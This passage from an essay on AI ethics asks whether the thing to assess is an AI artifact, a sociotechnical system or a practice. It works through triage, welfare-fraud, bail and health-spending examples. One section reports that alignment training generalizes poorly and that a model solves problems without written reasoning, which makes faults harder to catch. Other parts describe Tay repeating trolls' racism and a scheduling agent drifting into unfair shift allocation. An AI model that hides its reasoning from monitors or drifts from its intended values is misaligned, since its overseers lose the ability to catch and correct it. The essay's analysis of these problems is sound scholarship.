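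Ferrario's profile seems more useful as a list of what an approval relied on than as a test of identity. If retraining makes the triage system less accurate for older patients, the assessor should reopen the finding on fairness but may be able to leave the finding on data security in place. An assessor can do this without deciding whether it is still the same system after the update, so the artifact can remain the unit of assessment even if the puzzle about the ship has no solution. But the approval may also have relied on nurses checking every patient the system marks as low priority, which belongs on the list even though it is not a property of the artifact.

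## Objections to treating AI as a bounded, designed and fixed object

Some critics would see the triage approval's reliance on nurses' checks as a sign of a deeper mistake in the artifact view, which assumes that an AI system has a boundary, that somebody designed it, and that it stays fixed long enough to judge. Each assumption has its own critics, and a person can accept one objection without accepting the others.

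### "AI" as a single thing

People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous or overrated usually assume that it is a single thing. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how AI came to seem like a thing. Part of her answer is what the philosopher of science Helen Verran calls a "hardening of the categories". Once AI counts as a settled category, techniques labelled AI attract further investment. Critics can also help to settle the category, since anyone who warns about what "AI" will do accepts that such an agent exists. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman also describes a "strategic vagueness" that benefits AI's promoters. Journalists, policymakers and the public are unsure what the term refers to and assume that someone else knows. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, also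 study AI as a political concept, through the public statements of influential technology commentators.

Suchman wants critics to look more closely at where particular techniques operate, what politics surround them and what effects they have. She does not deny that the techniques exist.

This is a good objection to any verdict on AI in general. The claim "AI is unfair to older patients" would have to cover the triage system, the parcel-sorting machines and Grok, and no evidence could support it. But the vagueness of the term "AI" does not make the individual systems vague, just as people can count the chairs in a room without being able to say exactly what counts as furniture.

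It is harder to say what counts as part of an online AI product than part of a chair. Claude, for example, comes with a router and safety classifiers as well as the model. An assessor has to decide which of these to assess, and two assessors could reasonably decide differently. But they can record the decision with version numbers and dates, and that boundary is sufficient even if it is partly a matter of choice. Suchman's request for specifics is even a reason to assess particular products, provided that the assessor also records where each one runs and whom it affects.

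### What an abstraction leaves out

Computer science students learn early to use *abstraction*, which means treating a system as a black box described only by its inputs and outputs. Programmers rely on it, but in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers on fair machine learning took it too far by treating fairness as a property of the box. They argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that attributing it to a tool on its own is a "category error".

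They describe five ways of making this mistake, which they call traps. The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that has to be fair. Their example is a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The outcome that matters to the defendant is release, bail or detention, and a judge decides that after seeing the score. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants. The judge overrules one in four of its recommendations to release a Black defendant and follows all the others. The court then releases 60% of white defendants but only 45% of Black defendants, even though the tool's makers can truthfully report that its recommendations have no racial gap.

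The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture what fairness means. Journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had different error rates for different groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics cannot settle which measure matters, because that depends on how the errors affect people. A false positive in hiring leads to an unnecessary interview, whereas in a bail hearing it can keep someone in jail. Fairness also depends on the reasons for a decision, which outputs don't reveal. Firing someone may be legal if the reason is poor work, but it is illegal if the reason is race.

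The portability trap is the mistake of assuming that a tool that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Selbst and colleagues compare this to the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that were developed in France and failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Akrich calls designers' expectations about users a "script", which is close to a use plan. A risk score developed for one court may have similar problems in another court in the same country.

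However, "category error" seems too strong. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so nobody could discover the danger by analysing the chocolate alone. A dog owner should still keep it out of reach. Similarly, whether a risk score is unfair can depend on the people it scores and the court that uses it. If the score exaggerates the risk that Black defendants pose, it is faulty, and its makers should correct it whatever the judges do.

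An assessor may have to look well outside the code to find such a fault. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, discuss a study of a social network whose algorithm showed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. The algorithm auctioned each advertising slot, and slots seen by younger women cost more because companies selling products compete for them. To save the employer money, the algorithm showed the advertisement to more men. Reading the code for signs of prejudice would not have revealed this, and Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias belonged to the whole arrangement of code, advertisers and social attitudes. But the algorithm was still a sensible thing to assess, because the company could have found the problem by running it in a real auction, and could have changed it without first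 reforming the advertisers.

The bail example, by contrast, shows that the artifact is the wrong unit of assessment for at least one kind of ethical question. Whether the court treats defendants fairly depends on what the judge does with the score, so no test of the score alone, however thorough, can settle it.

Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation or a regulation, inside the boundary. They accept that including the whole network of people and things would lose the benefits of abstraction. They also want anyone who guarantees fairness to state which parts of the system the guarantee covers. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that staff in a hospital or an employment office use abstraction just as programmers do, because nobody could work with every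 other department's details in view. Abstraction goes wrong when it leaves out context that matters. For example, a tool that helps caseworkers make decisions can pass a statistical test of fairness in a public service that gives people no way to complain about its mistakes. Since the context keeps changing, and people disagree about which parts of it matter, someone has to keep reviewing the boundary.

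Assessors who widen the boundary around a product may still not ask whether it should exist. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap, in which an assessor who starts from the technology and works outwards never considers doing without it. Similarly, Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that the ethics programmes of technology companies and universities concentrate on the choices of individual engineers and neglect sources of harm that engineers rarely control, such as monopoly power and business models that depend on collecting data about the public. A company could get every product through an ethical assessment and still do most of its damage through these other sources. This is a strong reason to assess more than products, though it does not excuse faults in the products themselves.

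### Behaviour that nobody specified

Calling something designed suggests that somebody decided how it would behave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that this is not true of generative AI. A character in a video game says a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows in any detail why it chooses one word over another. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who often says that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth, as they would for a plant or a colony of bacteria.

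Claude once promised Anthropic's employees that it would bring them their snacks itself, and said they would know it by its blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic trains the model to be warm and conversational, but reports that human-like behaviour appears to arise by default, without developers having to work to produce it.

Deliberate attempts to give a model good values can also fall short. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wants to use the team's methods to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which suggests that developers can't yet do so reliably.

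This makes the embodied-value condition hard to apply, because it requires the value to come from the design. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to be honest, and it admits its mistakes when writing code but not when giving medical advice. Nobody knows the full range of situations in which the chatbot is honest, whereas the manufacturer of a kitchen scale that is accurate only up to five kilograms prints that limit on the front.

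Developers do have some influence over how far a value extends. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching it why some actions are better than others worked better. Fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, even though they looked nothing like the tests. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning, a late stage of training, and adopt different values if they trained earlier on different documents about how the model was supposed to behave. The people who choose the fine-tuning therefore cannot determine a model's values by intention alone. But people also chose the earlier documents, so the values still depended on design decisions, including some made before fine-tuning.

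All these findings come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and all concern language models. A triage system that can only output "high" or "low" has far fewer ways to surprise its makers.

People routinely assess things that nobody specified in full, and they can do so without relying on anyone's intentions. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors could assess it without that explanation because they needed to know what a given dose did to patients. Breeders can't specify a guide dog's temperament, so guide dog schools test each dog and turn many away.

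This reply works better for the triage system than for a chatbot. A drug trial covers a stated dose for a stated condition, but people ask chatbots for almost anything, and tests can cover only a small part of that. Testers may also learn less from reading a chatbot's output. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes faults harder to catch this way.

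An assessor of a learned system therefore can't rely much on design documents, and should limit the verdict to the kinds of use that the tests covered. Retraining weakens the verdict further. If developers can't predict which behaviours training will affect, a change aimed at one may alter another, and the old results for both are in doubt until someone repeats the tests. The assessor still has reason to test the artifact.

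### Values that change after release

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the idea that designers can put a value into an AI system and leave it there. They argue that code and values are different kinds of thing. A programmer may write 0 for "male" and 1 for "female", but the numbers only mean this because people agree that they do. This is true, but it doesn't show that code can't contain values, since the ink on a contract also depends on such agreement for its meaning and the contract still contains a promise.

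Johnson and Verdicchio's discussion of the Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, is harder to answer. Suppose that the system intercepts every missile Hamas fires. A defender of embodied values would say that it embodies the value of protecting Israeli lives, because it was designed to protect them and does. Then Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, and people die. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether Hamas has now "disembedded" the value, even though the code is the same and only the attackers' behaviour has changed. They conclude that the value was never in the system. People attribute values to it because of its effects on things they care about, and those who see the Iron Dome as a tool of hegemony attribute different ones.

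According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel already describes designers as embedding values in AI through repeated design and redesign. On this account, the Israeli military would respond to the new tactic by updating the code. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that this may describe the engineering well, but object that it leaves out everyone except the designers. Van de Poel's account shows that someone can believe AI embodies values without believing that design stops at release, but it doesn't explain what happened to the value between the attack and the update.

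Last winter's flu vaccine may work badly this winter because the virus has changed, even though the vaccine has not. It still works against the old strain, and the claim that it protected people was only ever true of the strains then in circulation. Likewise, the Iron Dome can protect well against one kind of attack and poorly against another. Its assessor has to say which attacks the verdict covers, and reassess it when the attackers change their methods.

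Johnson and Verdicchio's own account is *co-production*, the thesis that technology and society shape each other, including what people mean by their values. They write that respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. An experiment that passed review in 1960 could therefore fail an identical review in 1980. Perhaps the experiment had been wrong all along and people had only just noticed, but either way the old approval was no longer any use.

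A technology can help change the standard by which people judge it. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee such effects the ripple effect trap, and illustrate it with risk scores used in sentencing. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score for the risk of reoffending bears mainly on incapacitation, which means keeping dangerous people locked up. Judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight, and may then think the tool more useful than they would have before it arrived.

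Despite co-production, it is still worth looking for faults in the artifact. Johnson and Verdicchio's other example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what people tweeted at it. Internet trolls organised to teach it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio would call Tay racist only if "Tay" includes the people it learned from. The trolls supplied the racism, but Microsoft released a bot that would repeat it. A tester could have discovered this by tweeting a few slurs at it.

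A verdict on an artifact goes out of date as the world and people's values change. An assessor can allow for this by dating the verdict and stating the conditions and standards behind it. A date would not help when a judge overrules the risk score, because the court could be treating defendants unfairly even on the day the score passes its test.

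## The sociotechnical system as the unit

To evaluate how a court treats defendants, an assessor needs to consider the judge as well as the risk score. The sociotechnical system, which is made up of technology, people and social rules, is one unit that includes both. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the study of such systems to 1950s research on the social upheaval that machines brought to coal mining, and criticizes the loose way people in AI often use the word "sociotechnical".

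In 2020, Ibo van de Poel made the idea more precise for AI. He lists the kinds of parts in a sociotechnical system, then explains when each part, and finally the whole system, embodies a value.

### Five kinds of parts

Civil aviation needs runways, aeroplanes and luggage conveyors, but also pilots, air-traffic controllers, and rules about who may fly and who pays after a crash. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues point out in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (2006) that without the people and the rules it is hard to say what makes a runway and a luggage conveyor parts of one system. Traditional sociotechnical systems therefore have three kinds of parts: technical artifacts, human agents and *institutions*, meaning social rules such as laws or habits, not organisations.

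AI adds two more kinds of parts. *Artificial agents* are programs or robots that respond to their surroundings and can adapt their behaviour without a person stepping in. *Technical norms* are the rules in code that govern these agents, much as institutions govern people. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, adds both on the grounds that only human agents used to combine autonomy, interactivity and adaptivity. Van de Poel's term "AI system" covers all five kinds of parts, so it is much broader than a model and its software.

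The parts differ in whether they can embody a value:

- Technical artifacts can, if they promote a value because their makers designed them for it.
- Institutions can, on the same condition. The Dutch rule that cars drive on the right embodies safety, because people made it for safety and it keeps drivers safe when they all follow it. If hardly anyone followed it, it would still embody safety but would not realize it.
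- Human agents cannot. They have values, but nobody designed them.
- Artificial agents can, because people design them. They cannot put values into other things, because they have no intentions of their own.
- Technical norms can, if human designers wrote them for a value and running them promotes it. Agents can also arrive at norms by interacting with one another, and those norms embody nothing.

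The requirement for human designers looks awkward now that coding agents write software. If an engineer asks a coding agent to make a hiring program fairer, and the agent writes a rule that works, no human wrote the rule. It still seems right to say that the engineer designed the rule, because the engineer specifically asked for more fairness. That seems less right if the engineer only asked for "a good hiring program" and the agent added the rule unprompted.

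People may not embody values, but they affect which values the system realizes. Because they can break rules, they are a risk to any value that depends on those rules. They can also notice when a rule produces a bad result, and then improvise or campaign to change the rule. For example, a caseworker who phones a confused claimant instead of sending a third letter may do more for fairness than anything in the office's manual.

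### How an agent can lose a value

An artificial agent *disembodies* a value it originally embodied if it adapts itself so that it no longer promotes that value. For example, a delivery company might design a scheduling agent to share out night shifts equally. The agent learns from drivers' responses, and because some drivers never complain, it gradually gives them most of the nights. Nobody has redesigned the agent, and the company still wants equal shares, but the agent no longer embodies fairness.

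Better tests before release might not have caught this. Van de Poel distinguishes ignorance, where developers cannot know what will happen, from *indeterminacy*, where the outcome depends on later events and choices. The scheduling agent's behaviour was indeterminate until the drivers started complaining or keeping quiet. Van de Poel therefore wants people to monitor such agents and store earlier versions they can go back to. Going back would restore equal shifts, but the old version would presumably start learning the same behaviour again.

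Giving the agent an explicit representation of fairness that it can reason about could help it uphold fairness in situations its designers did not foresee. But an agent that picks up its values from its surroundings can also pick up bad ones, as Tay did. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) agrees with van de Poel that AI can carry moral values, and locates them in the objectives that developers optimise an agent for and the behaviour it learns as a result. If so, a representation of fairness will not protect the drivers unless it affects what the agent learns to do.

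Strictly speaking, disembodiment requires the agent to adapt itself, and few products adapt themselves. When engineers retrain a model and it loses a value, that counts as bad redesign by people. Cursor's Composer is in between, because the company runs the training but users' reactions determine much of what the model learns.

### When the whole system embodies a value

Hardly anyone designs a whole sociotechnical system. A welfare office, for example, is the product of decades of laws, budgets and software purchases, and no designer ever considered all of it. This makes it hard to apply the simplest condition for a whole system, which is copied from the one for artifacts and requires that the system promote a value because its designers made it for that value.

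Van de Poel therefore relaxes the condition. A sociotechnical system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the components people designed for that value. It promotes the value if the value results when people follow the relevant institutions and the artificial agents follow their technical norms.

Under this condition, a system can embody fairness even if most of its parts have nothing to do with fairness and some of its staff do not care about it. People can then also give an existing system a new value by changing a single part. An institution is often a good part to change, because institutions govern both how people treat each other and how they use the technology.

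The condition's weakness is that it assumes people follow the rules. Suppose an office requires a caseworker to check every accusation of fraud, but caseworkers have forty seconds for each and approve them all. Following the rule would protect innocent people, so the system embodies fairness, and the account can only add that this value is not realized when innocent people lose their benefits. A defender could reply that institutions include habits, such as approving every accusation. But then the office has two conflicting institutions, and the condition does not determine which is "relevant", so an assessor has to observe what the caseworkers do.

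### The welfare-fraud example

*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) discusses an algorithm that helps a government agency find welfare fraud. Its fairness measures matter, but so does whether staff may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can object, supply more evidence and appeal to someone independent.

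Suppose a model checks 10,000 benefit claimants and flags 500 for suspected fraud, of whom 150 are guilty and 350 are innocent. In one office, a caseworker reviews each flag before any payment stops. The reviews clear 280 of the innocent people (80%), and the other 70 wrongly lose their benefits. In a second office with the same model and an identical caseload, payments stop automatically, so all 350 lose their benefits before anyone hears their side. Any test of the model alone would give the same result in both offices, but the second office treats claimants far less fairly.

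A better model might not make up for the missing review. If the developer reduced the number of innocent people flagged from 350 to 200, the second office would still wrongly stop benefits for all 200, nearly three times as many people as the first office does with the worse model.

Review can also introduce an unfairness that the model does not have. Suppose that 100 of the 350 innocent people read the official language poorly, and that the caseworker's letter gives them two weeks to send documents. The reviews clear 230 of the other 250 people but only 50 of these 100. They still clear 80% of innocent people overall, but half of those who read the language poorly lose their benefits, compared with 8% of the others. An audit of the model would not find this problem, which the office could fix by rewriting the letter.

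The model's errors still matter ethically. Seven in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, and they come under suspicion in both offices because it flagged them.

Suppose the first office cuts its reviewing staff, and hurried reviews clear only 40% of the innocent people. The number who wrongly lose benefits rises from 70 to 210. The verdict on the office should no longer stand, even though a verdict on the model alone would, and this is a large part of the case for assessing the wider unit. Assessing the wider unit is also a practical burden, because staff and budgets change all the time. The assessor could make the verdict conditional on the clearance rate staying near 80%. However, the office can't calculate that rate from its own records, because it doesn't know which of the people it penalised were innocent. It would have to reinvestigate a sample of them. There are also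 few ready-made tools for this work, and *Measuring What Matters* found that current practice lacks measures of how a system's components affect one another.

### Institutions, culture and governance

Kudina and van de Poel argue that a sociotechnical approach includes three things that other approaches tend to neglect. One is institutions, such as the review rule. They say that even research on how people interact with AI does not always account for the social rules that apply to those people.

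Another is culture. People's beliefs and expectations enter the training data, and using the system can then reinforce or challenge them. If caseworkers have long suspected young single men, they will have investigated more of them and found more fraud. A model that learns from these cases may flag young single men more often, which the caseworkers then take as confirmation. Culture also affects how much people trust a system, so the 80% clearance rate is not fixed. The same caseworkers might clear fewer people if their managers regarded the model as infallible.

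The third is governance. Kudina and van de Poel think ethical guidelines and careful design are not enough, because somebody has to coordinate technical, social and economic choices, which requires politics. The welfare agency's managers can introduce a review, but they may need parliament to pay for the reviewers. Kudina and van de Poel also mention a real case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency's AI system wrongly put many citizens in high-risk categories.

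### Structural ethics

A speed bump and a police officer can both make drivers slow down. The sociologist Bruno Latour and some later philosophers have concluded that artifacts can be moral agents too. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, accepts that artifacts have moral effects but denies that they are moral agents. Moral agents can think about right and wrong, which a speed bump can't, and other people expect them to behave well and hold them responsible if they don't.

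Brey's alternative is *structural ethics*, which supplements the ordinary ethics of individuals by assessing arrangements of people and things. A *moral factor* is anything in an arrangement that helps determine a moral outcome or how someone behaves. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. For safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one.

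Structural ethics involves working out how an arrangement produces its results, judging whether the arrangement is good, and recommending changes. In Brey's example, whether a surveillance camera system protects privacy depends on the cameras and their software, but also on the operators, the protocols they follow, and who can enter the room where the images are displayed. An assessor can also study the software by itself, across the different arrangements in which people might use it. Structural ethics therefore includes assessing individual artifacts as well as whole arrangements.

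The artifact view had difficulty with the video site's recommender because nobody designed it to produce filter bubbles. Brey classes the recommender as an accidental negative factor, so an assessor can count the harm without showing that anyone intended it. The bread knife in a stabbing is also a negative factor, but this is less of a problem than it was for embodied disvalues. Calling the knife a factor makes it a candidate for change without implying that it is badly made, and the best change may be to something else in the arrangement. Brey assigns responsibility only to the people involved.

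### Where the system ends

The main objection to this unit is that assessors could draw its boundary anywhere. Kudina and van de Poel themselves note that people can speak of the banking system of the world, a country, one bank or a single branch. If assessors can choose freely among these, their choice could determine the verdict, since a company could leave out whatever goes wrong and a critic could add more of society until the system included a problem.

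Kroes and colleagues propose that a system includes whatever is necessary for its intended function and open to design. This rule distinguishes a system's parts from the people it serves. An airline could replace a pilot with an autopilot, but replacing the passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd. The rule works well for an aeroplane, whose function is clear. But if the welfare system's function is to stop payments to fraudsters, the caseworkers' review is not part of it, because the model stops those payments without any review. If its function is to pay everyone what the law entitles them to, the review is essential. A minister and a claimant may well choose different descriptions of the function, and that choice is the moral disagreement itself. Kroes and colleagues admit that their rule becomes questionable for large systems, where many parties have their own view of the function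 and nobody can impose one on the rest.

A rule based on causal influence avoids this problem. Brey's networks include everything that helps to determine the moral outcome, so the review is part of the system whatever the minister thinks the system is for. But the rule can include too much, because causes go back a long way. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who apply the five kinds of parts to AI that designs surgical tools and to self-driving taxis, count as a stakeholder anyone who may affect the system or be affected by it, even indirectly. For the surgical tools, this already means eight groups, from radiologists to the colleges that certify surgeons. For a welfare system, it would include every voter and every newspaper that has run a story about benefit cheats. Being affected by a system also doesn't make someone a component of it. The claimants' interests count because the system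 can harm them, and would count even if they had no influence on it.

The remaining rule is to include whatever the responsible organisation can change. This adapts advice from the *STPA Handbook*, an engineering guide to hazard analysis, in which John Thomas calls a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives and advises engineers to include the parts over which the designers have some control. For example, engineers at a nuclear power plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind.

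The three rules give different results for the invented welfare agency:

| Part | Needed to stop payments to fraudsters | Influences who loses benefits | Within the agency's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income records from the tax office | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by caseworkers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent appeal tribunal | No | Yes | No |
| Newspaper campaign against fraud | No | Yes | No |

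Control seems the best rule for drawing the system's boundary, because the organisation that receives the verdict can then act on every part inside it. The rule should include indirect control. Otherwise, an agency could hand its reviews to a contractor and say that it no longer controls them, even though it chose the contractor, wrote the contract and can end it. Similarly, an agency that buys its model from a vendor still controls whether to use it.

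Things outside the boundary can still affect the verdict. The plant's engineers have to plan for a wind that blows towards the city. If appeals to the tribunal take a year, the agency should be more reluctant to stop payments before a review. Assessors can therefore use causal influence to find out what matters, and control to separate what the organisation should change from what it has to allow for.

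The objection is right that this makes the boundary depend on the organisation, so the agency, the vendor and the ministry will each have a different one. But that does not make the boundary arbitrary. Whether an agency can change its own review procedure is a matter of fact, and if a company leaves its own complaints department out of an assessment, other people can point out the mistake.

### Whether the question still belongs to AI ethics

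Frank and Klincewicz have a different worry. If the target of the analysis is the whole sociotechnical system, they write, it may be unclear whether the question belongs to ethics or to another field, such as law or law enforcement. They think this matters in practice because scholars, governments and the media have limited time, and attention to "AI ethics" leaves less for other subjects. Confusion about the subject also leads to confusion about who is an expert on it.

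Whether a state may stop someone's benefits before hearing from them is an old legal question, and it would arise even if clerks picked the suspects by hand. A person who knows how to test a model may have nothing useful to say about it. But whether the agency should switch the model on depends on the review, whichever discipline studies it, so the assessment needs a welfare lawyer as well as an engineer.

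The AI can also matter to the legal question. Suppose clerks used to find 20 suspects a month, and two caseworkers had time to investigate each one properly. If a model now finds 500 in an afternoon, and the law and the caseworkers stay the same, the caseworkers can no longer investigate each suspect as the law assumes they do. One way to test whether AI belongs in the analysis is to ask whether the problem would remain if people did the same task at human speed.

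### The verdict on the triage system

In the triage case, the hospital is the responsible organisation. It controls the triage rules, its data engineers, what clinicians tell families, and its contract with the provider. The outbreak is outside its control, like the wind at the power plant, but the hospital has to plan for it.

Strictly speaking, the model did not disembody any value, since the provider and the engineers changed it themselves. The system probably still embodies the value of saving years of life, because the model's results are as accurate as before and feed into a process intended to serve that value. It is less certain that the system realizes the value, because some clinicians no longer trust it. If they have started to ignore the results, their accuracy does patients little good. The clinicians are part of the system, so their distrust is a change in the system itself,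 whereas on the artifact view it is only an opinion about the product.

The system fails on transparency for the same reason the artifact does. The hospital could make the system transparent without changing the model or the software's explanations by requiring a doctor to explain each low priority to the family in person, from the patient's chart.

The way the hospital and the provider arranged their work was also at fault. Both were changing the same system at once, and only a later review found that the explanations had become useless. The hospital should stop using the explanations with families and make someone responsible for checking the combined effect of both sets of changes. This judgment does not apply to the other hospitals that bought the system, because their engineers may have changed nothing and their doctors may already talk to every family.

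## The practice as the unit

The hospitals that bought the triage system may have different engineers and rules, but their emergency doctors trained in the same discipline and largely share its standards. An assessor can therefore ask both how one hospital uses the system and how it affects the practice of emergency medicine.

### Internal and external goods

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) defines a *practice* as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with goods of its own. People achieve these goods by trying to meet the activity's standards of excellence, and in doing so they extend their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not.

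MacIntyre explains these goods with the example of an adult who offers a candy-loving child with no interest in chess 50 cents' worth of candy to play once a week, and the same again for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, they have every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. Later the child may come to enjoy the strategic imagination that chess calls for, and then cheating would defeat the purpose of playing. Candy is an *external good* because the child could get it in other ways, while the pleasure of strategy is an *internal good*, available only to people who play chess or something very like it.

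A verdict on software can depend heavily on the practice in which people use it. Many chess players have improved by studying with engines at home, but a player who consults one during a tournament game is cheating. No test of the engine could reveal this difference. The tournament's rules could, but they exist for a reason. Even if the organisers abolished the ban, the game would lose most of its point if players consulted engines.

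Medicine also needs hospitals, and chess needs clubs. MacIntyre calls these organisations "institutions" and thinks no practice survives for long without them. But they have to pursue money and status to keep going, so they can corrupt the practice they support. If NaviHealth's former employees are right, this happened when managers turned a helpful prediction into a target for the length of patients' stays.

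### Three kinds of AI ethics

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti uses MacIntyre's idea to define one of three things that people mean by AI ethics. Software that marks school essays can illustrate all of them:

- *Ethics and AI* compares what a system does, and what people use it for, with moral commitments that already exist. An ethicist might ask whether the marking is fair and respects pupils' privacy, without knowing much about how the software works.
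- *Ethics in AI* tries to build such commitments into the system's data, training and model. An engineer might retrain the software so that it stops marking down pupils who write in dialect.
- *Ethics of AI* studies how AI systems and the practices they enter shape each other. Pupils may start to write whatever the software rewards, and teachers who no longer read essays may lose track of what each pupil finds hard. The teachers may also shape the software, if the marks they correct become training data for the next version.

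The software could be fair, protect privacy and be unaffected by dialect, and still make teaching worse. Ratti thinks this matters ethically because people pursue much of what they value in life through practices such as teaching and science.

Ratti also argues that nobody can predict these effects from the system alone. A recommender creates filter bubbles partly because its users see little news elsewhere. The same recommender might do much less harm among people who read a newspaper every morning.

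### Capabilities and conversion factors

An assessor needs a way to tell whether a practice has got better or worse. Ratti's example is the *capability approach*, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to compare people's quality of life. It distinguishes *functionings*, which are things people do or are, from *capabilities*, which are the functionings they are actually free to choose. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that human dignity requires, including affiliation with other people and control over one's material environment.

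Having a resource does not guarantee a capability. A *conversion factor* is a condition that lets someone turn a resource into something they can do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) includes personal conditions such as reading skills, social ones such as gender roles, and environmental ones such as climate. A bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert.

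Ratti and Graves argue that conversion factors make "capability" practical for engineers, answering the objection that the term is as vague as "autonomy" or "justice". The assessor starts with the benefit claimed for a tool, identifies the capability it is supposed to expand, and then looks at the conversion factors, meaning what people need in order to benefit. For example, a tutoring app may be advertised as giving every child a better education, but a child may need a quiet room, a fast connection and a parent who can fix login problems to benefit from it.

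### When spending stood in for need

Ratti's main example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year at the time.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs and the quantity it predicted as well as its scores.

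They then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

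The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Because less money was spent on their care, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

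On Ratti's reading, spending indicates need only among people who can get care, and access to care is a conversion factor. Access depends on other conversion factors, such as a stable income, health insurance and living near a clinic. The developers had assumed that everyone had these to the same degree.

Insurance can't explain the gap in this study, though, because every patient had it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and problems in the relationship between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. This finding supports the practice view better than the insurance example does, since trust between doctor and patient is part of medicine.

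The remedy, however, was a change to the artifact. The researchers suggested that the manufacturer predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. In the manufacturer's national data on 3,695,943 patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new measure reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This did not require reforming American medicine first. But the change only corrected who qualified for extra help, and did not remove the barriers that had kept spending on Black patients low.

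### The magic eight ball

Some wrongs would remain even if the AI were removed. Frank and Klincewicz imagine a magic eight ball that predicts reoffending. Their example suggests that we can find these wrongs by checking whether an objection still applies when a cruder device replaces the AI. An objection to predictive policing itself would still apply, unlike an objection to biased training data.

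The test finds wrongs that would occur in a practice with any tool, but it can miss those that arise because people trust a particular one, which are central to Ratti's ethics of AI. A model that looks scientific can change how officers judge the people they meet. This effect disappears when the eight ball replaces the model, because no police force would reorganise its patrols around a toy and few officers would defer to one.

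### How ethical concerns get lost

A practice also influences AI before release, because developers' training and jobs affect what they notice. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, who worked in law enforcement, business, research, survivor support and other settings. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026 and lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel coded the transcripts, compared the cases and looked closely at material that contradicted their emerging interpretation.

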